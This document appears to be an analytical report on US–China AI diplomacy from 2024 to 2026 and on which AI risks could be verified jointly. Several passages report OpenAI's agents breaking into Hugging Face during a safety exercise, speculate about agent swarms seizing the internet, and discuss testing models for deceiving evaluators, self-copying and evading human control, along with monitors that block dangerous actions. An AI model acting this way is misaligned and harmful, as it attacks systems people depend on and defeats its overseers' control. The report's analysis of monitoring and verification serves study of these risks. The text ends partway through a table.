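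Refusal would also leave the United States unprepared if it later wanted a stronger agreement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the talks with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. IFP presents this as a way to keep an option open. Verification methods take time to develop, and if the United States waited for an emergency, it would have to trust China, which Harding says it should not do.

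### Whether a lead makes China more willing

Bessent's claim about bargaining power, unlike the argument about time, faces the problem of Pauly's assurance dilemma, which suggests that greater strength makes a state's promise of later restraint less believable. A lead could therefore make China both keener on a deal and more afraid to accept one. In the worked example above, China should hold back only if it thought the probability of American honesty was above 0.5. A longer American lead would lower the value to China of open competition, which was 1, making a deal more attractive. It would also lower the value of holding back while the United States cheated, which was 0, making a deal riskier.

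Suppose the lead lowers China's payoff from competition to 0 and its payoff from being cheated to −0.5, with the other payoffs unchanged. The threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, so China is easier to persuade. If the lead instead lowers them to 0.5 and −1, the threshold rises to 0.6, and China needs more trust than before. A lead therefore helps only if it lowers China's payoff from competition more than its payoff from being cheated.

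The second set of numbers seems more realistic for a pause in training, because a leading country that secretly kept training might make its advantage permanent. Neither value would change much for incident warnings. The lead probably gave Washington little extra bargaining power over the September agreement, and may make the more ambitious agreements harder to reach.

China could also wait. If Bessent is right that the leader sets the terms, a country that is behind should sign as little as possible until it catches up, which might not take long with a gap of 6 or 7 months. The very large lead Amodei describes could remove this incentive by convincing Beijing that its terms would only get worse, but Chinese leaders do not appear convinced. Xi is spending heavily to make China self-sufficient in AI, and NDTV reports that the country has kept narrowing the gap despite the controls.

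Talk of a permanent lead gives Beijing further reason to catch up before it negotiates. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Hendrycks and colleagues have raised sabotage as one possibility. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another.

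Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, thinks it is unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". In his letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, he accepts that the case for export controls may be sound but wants more emphasis on what both countries stand to lose. He was too pessimistic about a narrow deal, since China agreed to the incident channel less than two weeks after the essay. Amodei also does not speak for the US government, and Trump's language has been no gentler.

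Waiting is a poor strategy for China when the dangers may arrive before it catches up. If Amodei is right that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within 6 to 12 months, China could be among the victims while it is still behind. Beijing can deal with this by signing a narrow agreement now and putting off the rest, which is consistent with what it did in September.

If the American lead is what makes China willing to negotiate, and that lead is shrinking, then Washington's bargaining position is strongest now. Delaying a serious offer makes sense only if the United States can widen its lead, and years of export controls have not stopped China from narrowing the gap. An official who accepts Bessent's reasoning but doubts that the controls will work better in future should want to make the offer soon.

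## What happened in the US–China AI talks of 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI under two US presidents between 2024 and 2026, and the three positions imply different courses for those talks. If the containment argument is right, Washington should have used the talks to slow Chinese companies, and Beijing should have resisted. Supporters of a carve-out would expect the talks to survive new chip controls and hostile speeches. Those who want to secure the American lead first would expect Washington to concede little, and Bessent, at least, would expect it to set the terms.

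### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The official dialogue goes back to a meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials then met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate technical questions of AI governance. The National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had earlier talks on climate. The Americans were more interested in national security and the governance of the technology.

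If that is right, China might accept an American offer it did not believe, because the talks themselves were useful. Its agreement would then be weaker evidence of trust than it appears.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' published accounts of the meeting include this. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with a later agreement, evidently this one. The newsletter also describes a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety after Geneva. About eight months of the freeze fell under Biden, so the dominance goal that Trump declared in January 2025 cannot explain all of it.

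Unofficial contacts continued. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* reports that experts from both countries built on the Lima consensus by discussing how AI might affect nuclear weapons. These talks kept the subject under discussion but could not commit either government to anything.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. During the visit, Bessent told CNBC that the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance*. He counted the planned talks among the meeting's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The talks were meant to produce his protocol on non-state actors.

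Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on May 19 that the two presidents had agreed on talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had described an agreement about a danger, but Guo spoke more generally of the two countries' need to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, and he mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the talks might be broader than those of 2024 and could cover AI's effect on society, such as on jobs for young people.

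Beijing's interest seems to have come from Mythos, the Anthropic model that had exposed weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first saw reports of its abilities as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. They later worried that American companies could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and logistics systems vulnerable.

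Lee's account is one analyst's reading, but it is the best evidence that suspicion of American motives can ease. These officials became more willing to talk because the danger looked real, as one would expect from the mutual-interest argument, and not because of any American gesture. They still did not trust Washington, since they feared in part that American companies would have the tools and China would not.

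At the same time, the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese AI companies, but Beijing was holding up the deal. Earlier openings for chip sales had also failed because Chinese officials delayed purchases while they argued over whether the chips would make China more dependent on the United States. Lee said China's leading AI companies were eager for the computing power but its security officials were suspicious. Six months later, Bessent still spoke of a "paucity" of H200 orders, according to Mint.

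The H200 sales fit badly with both the containment charge and Bessent's view that a lead brings bargaining power. Washington can use chips as leverage only if China is willing to depend on them, and some powerful people in Beijing evidently are not. Their caution makes sense given David Sacks's argument that Chinese AI should run on American chips.

In October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, the United States and China pledged not to take steps that the other saw as major escalations, such as new American controls on semiconductors. Paul Triolo wrote in the DigiChina forum that the main purpose of Trump and Xi's May summit was to reaffirm this pledge, and that this did not appear to happen.

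### New York and Washington, September 2026

On July 21 Reuters reported plans for talks in September, which would be the first official US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing had signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai that month, according to Asia Times (2026). They also predicted that the United States would further tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did within four months. Their comments were closer to the containment charge than anything Chinese officials said about the talks.

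Bessent and Trade Representative Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on Sunday, September 20. The Chinese state news agency's account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about economic and trade consultations. It ends with a single sentence reporting, without details, that the two teams had discussed AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported for Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Bessent spent that weekend working on the incident channel.

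Economic officials had now taken over the talks from diplomats. They were more senior than the officials who led the 2024 talks, but the change also tied the talks to the trade negotiations, in which chip controls are one of the main disputes.

Before the summit in Washington, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and he claimed that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi called on both countries to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". This call for action is still compatible with Trump's wish to change nothing if Xi wanted no new limits on AI beyond that principle.

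The White House published its account of the results late on September 25, and China published its own the next day. The wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quotes the White House fact sheet, and from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | White House | China |
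|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agree to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
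| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI | No such agreement |

Apart from the terminology, the two versions match so closely that the negotiators probably worked from a common draft. Neither government claimed a concession that the other left out, although this often happens after summits. The differences over the date and the status of the dialogue hardly matter.

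The difference over the name could matter more. Washington still had no federal definition of "super intelligence". If the definition covered only the most advanced systems, Beijing might expect to use the channel for an accident with an ordinary AI program when Washington did not. Guo kept saying "AI" after the summit, so the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the new term looks doubtful.

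Both versions include the word "benefits". Bessent had presented the talks as a way to deal with dangers, but Chinese officials also wanted to discuss development, which this wording allows. A Chinese negotiator could use it to bring up access to American chips, although Greer had excluded chip controls from the talks. The wording is a small concession to Beijing, or possibly a phrase each side was content to interpret differently.

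Both versions also leave out most of what would make the arrangement work, including a definition of an incident, a non-use pledge and a commitment to report anything specific. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the line. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

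CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts still valued the working groups it set up because they could keep disputes from escalating.

Guo gave Beijing's official response on September 28, when a reporter asked whether the talks were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he replied that China would keep talking to the United States but that the UN should be the main channel. He also called the talks integral to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase from the first item on China's list of results. As in 2024, China seems to have valued the AI talks partly for the sake of the wider relationship. This creates a risk that it could suspend them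 over a dispute on another issue, such as Taiwan.

Follow-up was slow, at least in public. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask "the competent Chinese authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. She may have said this only because He Lifeng, rather than the Foreign Ministry, was in charge of the talks.

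### Shenzhen, November 2026

On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the next summit would advance the dialogue. On November 16, three days before Trump was to meet Xi, his administration announced two measures aimed at Chinese AI.

The more important measure was an interim Commerce Department rule. Existing controls restricted direct sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips in data centers abroad. According to Mint, the administration now restricted this remote access to AI chips and servers and increased its scrutiny of processor exports to several countries. Bessent expected no change in the administration's policy on Nvidia's chip exports. Chinese companies could therefore still apply to buy H200s under license, which few were doing, but it became harder for them to rent the better chips they presumably wanted more.

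On the same day, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, announced a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reports that it covers goods and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a real military or intelligence advantage. The partners also planned a joint working group on subjects including AI security and resilience. Some of the same work on safe AI might thus take place in a group formed partly to keep technology from China. Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that no one should form exclusive "small circles".

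Beijing was harsher about the chip rule, warning on November 17 of countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It could have called the rule a breach of the Busan pledge, since new semiconductor controls were the main American step the pledge was meant to prevent.

The rule is fairly weak evidence about American intentions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that China thinks there is a 0.3 probability that Washington would honor mutual restraint. A government seeking only dominance might issue such a rule before a summit with probability 0.9. An honest government that also wanted a lead, as Amodei recommends, might do so with probability 0.6. China's estimate would then fall from 0.3 to about 0.22, still above the 0.17 needed for an agreement that limits its losses. On these invented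 numbers, the rule would make China less willing to accept a training pause, but a narrow agreement would remain barely acceptable.

Chinese officials would also have to guess how much the rule had to do with China policy. It was formally a Commerce rule, but Bessent's Treasury had helped write it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under growing scrutiny over his efforts to keep advanced chips out of China, and the week before, Bessent had faulted Lutnick's department for leaving a company off a trade blacklist. The timing may reflect a quarrel in Washington more than a message to Beijing. When CNBC asked Bessent whether the cabinet disagreed about how hard to be on China, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions.

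Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 and were warm in public. In Beijing's account of the meeting, Xi called for more coordination to manage AI risks and did not mention chips or the wider technological rivalry, although Beijing had threatened retaliation over chips two days earlier. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told the Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising because Beijing was concentrating on the broader direction of relations.

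Trump was less careful to keep the subjects apart. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA. He promised not to permit rules that would destroy the technology's potential. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, also includes the word "globalist", so he very probably used it, and opposing globalist regulation leaves room for a bilateral deal. But he also opposed "anything" that would control the technology, and a strict reader in Beijing could take that to include any binding agreement with China.

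By Bessent's account, the main result of the meeting was the rule on military AI, but neither government put it in a written statement. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

Xinhua's version of Xi's remarks, which Veja quotes in Portuguese, is much vaguer. Xi said the two countries should strengthen their communication and coordination to prevent AI-related security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He did not mention military decisions in that remark, and he was making a recommendation rather than reporting an agreement. He had used nearly the same phrase about human control at the White House in September.

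The two accounts do not contradict each other. Xi may have agreed in private to a more specific rule that China preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a rule about the armed forces. Either way, Shenzhen compares poorly with Lima. The 2024 nuclear statement appeared in both governments' accounts and Chinese experts could cite it later, whereas a Chinese general would have to rely on an American television interview to learn what Xi accepted in Shenzhen.

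Bessent's wording is also hard to apply because the first half covers "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions. If both halves are binding, a missile-defense system that fires without waiting for an operator would break the first but might comply with the second.

After Shenzhen, the two governments still had a session of the dialogue to hold. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a November report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said both sides had confirmed the 27th as the date and were preparing the session through their trade consultations. Officials were still discussing the agenda and who would attend. Both governments had published the date in September, but that does not show whether the session took place, who attended or what they agreed. According to the Straits Times, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

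### What each step cost and what China could check

The talks produced five results before the Shenzhen meeting. Simpler versions of the three questions from signaling theory apply to each: what the United States gave up, what China could check, and how Beijing responded.

| Step | What the United States gave up | What China could check | How Beijing responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials' time | Whether a second session followed | Let its diplomats lead; more than two years passed without another session |
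| Lima, November 2024 | The freedom to let AI decide on nuclear use, which it had not asked for | Almost nothing, since launch procedures are secret | Joined the statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing in the AI agreement; it had separately approved H200 sales | Whether talks followed, which they did | Confirmed the dialogue; held up the chips |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Some secrecy, if it ever reports an incident | The date of the next exchange; a missing warning, if the incident became public | Welcomed the dialogue; kept the UN as the main channel |
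| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear without a written rule | Nothing about military AI | Xi called for human control; Beijing threatened countermeasures over chips |

A government seeking only dominance could easily have taken all five steps, so China learned little from them about American aims. It may have learned more from the H200 licenses, which were never part of the AI talks. Of the agreements, the incident channel has the best chance of becoming informative. OpenAI and the Australian government both disclosed incidents involving OpenAI's agents, so a serious accident is quite likely to become public. If one affected China, Beijing would find out whether Washington had warned it first.

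The results count against the containment argument in one respect, because neither version of the September agreement limits what a Chinese company may build, how much computing power it may use or when it may release a model. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He dislikes rules for American companies, and as a result he did not ask for any that would slow Chinese ones. Chinese commentators were right that controls would tighten, but Washington tightened them openly through the Commerce Department and did not need the talks to do it. Supporters of the American lead would have predicted the same tightening, so it does little to show which side is right.

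The talks also gave little support to Bessent's expectation that the leader sets the terms. The White House could not get its preferred name for the technology into the Chinese text, and neither version mentions American standards. Kyle Chan's more modest explanation fits the events better. He told AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. On this account, the lead made Trump more willing to talk without making Xi more likely to accept American terms.

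The talks also achieved more under Trump, who had declared dominance as a goal, than under Biden, who had not. Biden's officials obtained one session and one sentence about nuclear weapons, while Trump's obtained a standing dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a reported rule on military AI. If the dominance goal had made American offers unbelievable, Trump's officials should have obtained less than Biden's. The comparison is rough, because AI was much more dangerous in 2026 and Beijing had new reasons to talk, but it at least shows that declaring dominance was not decisive.

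Supporters of a carve-out can point out that the dialogue survived the November chip rule, but it had so little content that Beijing lost nothing by continuing it. A harder test would be a new chip rule after the two sides had begun to exchange technical information, which China could then stop sharing. The trade truce could bring such a test soon, because the leaders extended it only until January 10, 2027, and He and Bessent are responsible for both trade and AI.

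Sun Chenghao told the Straits Times before the session planned for late November that success depended on turning the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. The two militaries were well ahead by that measure. Their working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3, and naval officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the summit to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel still had no public rules about what to report or whom to call. On the day of the summit, the Straits Times reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, a weaker commitment than their September agreement to establish a channel.

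## Which dangers can be separated from the competition

Rules for the incident channel would have to specify what each government tells the other, and how much it can safely share depends on the danger. A warning that a program has escaped reveals less than the program's test results, and a visit to the data center that runs it would reveal far more. Political scientists have studied this problem in arms control, where each side wants to see more than the other wants to show. Their theories concern limits on weapons, so they need some adapting to cover promises to send warnings or share tests.

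### Why checking is hard

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to stop an arms race that costs both of them money. A government can prove that it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors in, but Coe and Vaynman think agreements are rare because inspections reveal too much else. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it.

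In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the watched state has no reason to cheat covertly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the watcher can offer for compliance, which a cheater loses when caught. G is how much better off the cheater is after succeeding than after being punished, and k is the cost of trying.

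Suppose that λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. If successful cheating is worth 60 to the watched state, the watcher must catch at least 44% of attempts to deter it. If it is worth 90, the watcher must catch at least 78%. If it is worth 20 or less, the watched state will keep its word even without monitoring.

This sets a minimum level of inspection. There is also a maximum, because an inspecting side that learns too much would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

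Inspections may also be unwelcome because they would expose a weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI company that protects its models poorly might dislike inspections for the same reason.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked which technologies make this problem worst. In 2023 they compared 24 that states have used to arm themselves, looking at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look harder when the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, they will see many unrelated secrets.

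Warships are widespread but easy to recognize, so governments between the wars could limit them without inspections. Civilian and military nuclear programs look alike, but nuclear technology has few uses, and states have accepted inspections because they reveal little about anything else. When a technology is widespread and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, as with drones and cyber weapons, states have almost never agreed to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this "dead zone". They suggest that governments try to limit how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, although this means reacting only after the damage is done.

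Their forecast concerns controls on military AI as a whole, and a carve-out would not have to cover so much. What matters is whether each government can check a particular promise. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four ways in which joint safety work could backfire:

- It could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere.
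- It could help the rival more than oneself.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It could give the rival an opening to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

They judge that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification methods and written protocols than on shared infrastructure or model evaluations. They examined the risks of cooperation and left its benefits for later research, so an area that ranks well on their list might still not be worth pursuing.

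### Human control of nuclear command

An agreement on nuclear command can be little more than a sentence long, and the United States and China published such an agreement after their 2024 meeting in Lima. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) mentions it alongside a similar recommendation from an international commission on military AI. The two governments could also exchange definitions of the steps a human must perform, as Sun Chenghao's proposal would require. This would reveal very little sensitive information, because officers can define a step without describing the equipment involved.

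A promise not to let AI order a nuclear launch would be hard to verify, because software that can order a launch looks the same from outside as software that only gives advice. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the command system itself. Governments usually tolerate nuclear inspections because the weapons have few uses, but no government would allow this one, since the inspector might learn how to disable its whole arsenal. A breach would probably be discovered only through a spy, a defector or an accident.

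The promise therefore has to hold without monitoring, which in Coe and Vaynman's model requires that the gain from cheating be small. The gain is probably small. Letting software decide would save a few minutes and might guarantee retaliation after an attack that killed the country's leaders. That guarantee would matter most to a government that feared a surprise strike, so the temptation to cheat could grow during a crisis. But the promise has nothing to do with who sells the best AI models, so keeping it would not reduce the American lead.

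An officer with four minutes to decide and a single recommendation from a computer is formally in control but may have little real control. Either government could end up in this gray area without cheating. Agreed definitions could help, for instance by requiring that officers also see the evidence behind a recommendation.

The vaguer Shenzhen understanding on major military operations is much harder to separate from the competition. Conventional forces use software for nearly everything, and both countries want an advantage from it. An inspector checking whether a human had approved an air strike would also see targeting methods, communications and much else.

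### Safeguards against biological weapons

Some safeguards belong at the companies that make DNA to order. Governments could compare their lists of dangerous sequences, methods for verifying customers, and the names of customers that suppliers have refused. Some of this information is sensitive, because a list of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker and a company's orders may show which drugs it is developing. But little of it concerns AI, and none would help a Chinese company build a better model.

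Breaches would be fairly easy to detect. The two governments could let an independent organization place test orders for forbidden sequences and report only which suppliers filled them. Coe and Vaynman recommend this kind of monitor because it can reveal compliance and nothing else. They warn that both sides must trust it, and cite reports that the United States infiltrated the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq. Since test orders require no access to laboratories, a dishonest monitor would do less harm than one inspecting a military base could.

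This scheme would cover only private misuse. It would not reveal whether a state was making biological weapons, which is very hard to check because the same organisms and equipment have peaceful uses. A carve-out can leave that question to other agreements.

The models are harder to deal with than the DNA suppliers, partly because the two countries may test for different things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, analyzed 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese, from governments, companies and a few other bodies. They found fairly strong agreement that AI could contribute to chemical and biological weapons. But a Chinese state-linked institute classed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. In American documents, the question was how much a model would add to what a weapons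 maker could already find out.

A model that refused to discuss pathogens might pass a test for forbidden content. An American tester would still want to know what it could do after someone had removed its refusals, as can happen with models that anyone can download. If Washington and Beijing exchanged only scores, each could badly misjudge the other's models.

Siddiqui and colleagues collected the study's documents in April 2024, and much of its American evidence comes from Biden's order on safe AI, which Trump later revoked. One Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. The study is still good evidence that the two countries could discuss the subject, but weaker evidence of what either government would accept in 2026.

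Test questions are the most dangerous thing to share, because a good question about making a pathogen shows which parts are difficult. Bucknall and colleagues add that a precise test also gives a target to any developer who wants the dangerous ability. The governments could agree on categories of ability and levels of concern while each keeps its own questions secret.

Each side could test the other's released models without permission. CAISI already evaluates Chinese models, many of which are free to download. Chinese testers have less access because American companies withhold some of their most powerful systems from them. Washington could correct this imbalance by arranging for a neutral laboratory to test American models, which would do little to reduce the American lead.

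### Alerts about runaway agents

An alert fits Vaynman and Volpe's advice to focus on behavior, since it describes what a system did and doesn't require inspecting how the system works. It would cover when the incident began, which computers the agents used, what they were trying to achieve, and whether anyone had stopped them.

An alert could reveal the flaw in ordinary software that the agents had exploited, as well as hint at their abilities. Revealing the flaw might be the worst leak, because the government receiving the alert could use it to break into computers in third countries until companies repaired it. The sender might first share enough detail to block the agents and withhold the flaw until a repair was ready.

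Bucknall and colleagues regard written protocols as fairly safe for rivals to develop together, because they mostly organize shared knowledge. These protocols include incident reporting, which could begin with a common definition of an AI incident. This supports joint work on the form of an alert, but sharing the contents of a real one could still be harmful.

The United States and China may have less common ground than one would hope. Siddiqui and colleagues compared Chinese and American documents on governance and found only weak overlap on information disclosure. Those documents dealt mostly with domestic rules, but governments that handle disclosure differently at home may also have different expectations of a warning from abroad.

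A missing alert would be discovered if the incident became public anyway, which is more likely in the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor without special arrangements. American companies, journalists and outside researchers have reported on American incidents in some detail, while a Chinese company could probably keep a similar incident quiet for longer. Beijing could therefore catch Washington breaking its promise more easily than Washington could catch Beijing. Americans who worry about this could ask China to publish its incident-reporting rules for Chinese companies.

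An alert would do little harm to the American lead. It would help a competitor much less than the model itself would, and it would be less useful once the developer had fixed the problem.

### Tests for loss of control

Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other attempts to restrain a race fail, since no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of a superintelligence. They are probably right about that interest, but better methods of control are also commercially valuable, which makes joint research harder. Customers will pay for a system that does what they ask. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and that also improved performance.

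Tests have a similar problem. If Chinese and American experts want to know whether a model can deceive its evaluators or copy itself to another computer, they have to draw out the best performance the model can give, because a half-hearted test may miss the ability. Techniques for doing this also tend to make models better at ordinary work. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A leading company would therefore be reluctant to share the techniques that make a test trustworthy.

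Other parts of testing are easier to share. Experts could agree on what counts as self-copying or deception, and use the same testing software, such as Inspect, which the British government's AI institute has released. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest evaluating the systems that supervise a model, such as software that blocks its dangerous actions. They think this carries less risk than evaluating the models directly, because it doesn't have to help a rival build a stronger model.

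The United States and China seem closer than they were in their concern about AI systems that evade human control. In documents from 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about this in China, but much more discussion of it in the United States. The version of China's safety framework current in 2026 explicitly mentions such behavior.

Breaches are very hard to notice. A government could falsely claim to have tested a model, or hide a bad result. Technical methods for proving that an audit took place are immature, and Bucknall and colleagues describe formal proofs that a system meets its specification as severely underdeveloped for language models. They note that a partner could also plant a flaw in a jointly built verification tool, and suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find faults.

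*The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that, as a preliminary step, each country tell the other where its major AI data centers are and how capable its internal models have become. This would help both judge whether the other was approaching a catastrophically dangerous system. Sharing locations could also help a saboteur, but large data centers are hard to hide anyway. The updates on internal models would reveal more, because a country in the lead would be telling its rival how far behind it was.

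*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) divides verification into review of commitments, checks on behavior and technical checks. The two governments could start by reviewing published commitments and testing released models, which would not require access to data centers. They would learn much less about unreleased models, which might be the most dangerous.

American companies lose little of their lead if experts agree on terms and share software for supervising models. They would lose more if a company had to hold back its model after a bad test result.

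### Protection of model weights

The theft of model weights seems at first to be a danger that could be separated from the competition. A criminal group that stole a powerful model could use it against either country, and Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about theft in documents from both. For example, the Chinese internet company Tencent had published a description of measures against insider leaks.

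Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop general standards together while keeping their own defenses secret. Countries already share cryptography standards without sharing the details of their own systems. Joint work might include ways for an outsider to confirm that a company protects its model weights without seeing the weights.

But each government suspects the other is the most likely thief. American companies would be reluctant to explain their defenses to engineers from the country they most want to keep out. The US government would also have mixed feelings about better security in Chinese laboratories, because part of CAISI's job is to help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects, and well-protected laboratories are harder to spy on.

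Beijing would have its own doubts about an agreement to stop theft. According to the ChinaTalk estimate discussed earlier, Chinese companies may be keeping up partly by stealing secrets. If so, such an agreement would lengthen the American lead, and the *Global Times* has already listed tighter security for weights among the measures meant to strangle Chinese AI. The agreement would also require little of Chinese companies that publish their weights, since published weights cannot be protected.

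A state's theft of model weights might never be discovered, because a thief can copy weights without removing them. The state would probably use cyber weapons, which are in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. A useful agreement would therefore have to cover only criminals and terrorists, and would give the two governments little protection from each other.

### How the five compare

The table applies the reasoning above to a limited agreement on each danger. Its verdicts are judgments, and the last two depend heavily on how far the agreement goes.

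| Danger | What the governments would exchange | What could leak | How a breach would show | Effect on the American lead | Can it be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | A promise and definitions of human decisions | Almost nothing without inspections | Through spies, defectors or an accident | None | Yes, but only as a promise that nobody can check |
| AI-aided biological weapons | Screening methods and levels of concern | Test questions and drug companies' orders | Through test orders and tests of released models | Very small | Yes |
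| Runaway agents | Warnings with technical details | The agents' abilities and the flaws they used | If an incident became public without a warning | Small | Mostly |
| Loss of control | Terms, testing software and tests of supervision | Techniques for drawing out abilities, and results | Hardly at all for unreleased models | Small, unless a bad result could stop a release | In part |
| Theft of model weights | General security standards | Weak points in a company's defenses | Perhaps never | Might lengthen it, at some cost to American intelligence | Only against private thieves |

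Biological safeguards are the easiest to separate from the competition because each side can check much of the other's compliance from outside. The nuclear promise is the safest to make but the hardest to verify, and it works only as long as neither government sees much advantage in breaking it.

### The Hugging Face attack as an alert

The 2026 incidents involving OpenAI's agents show what an alert would require in practice. The break-in at Hugging Face took place in July, during what VOA calls a safety exercise. Suppose the channel agreed on in September had already existed and Washington intended to use it honestly.

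OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage give the main dates. The third column below is imagined.

| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing | What the governments have not defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Nothing useful, since OpenAI had not traced the attack to its own agents | Whether the duty to warn begins with an event or with its discovery |
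| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That someone had attacked a major AI platform, which was now public | Whether to report incidents of unknown origin |
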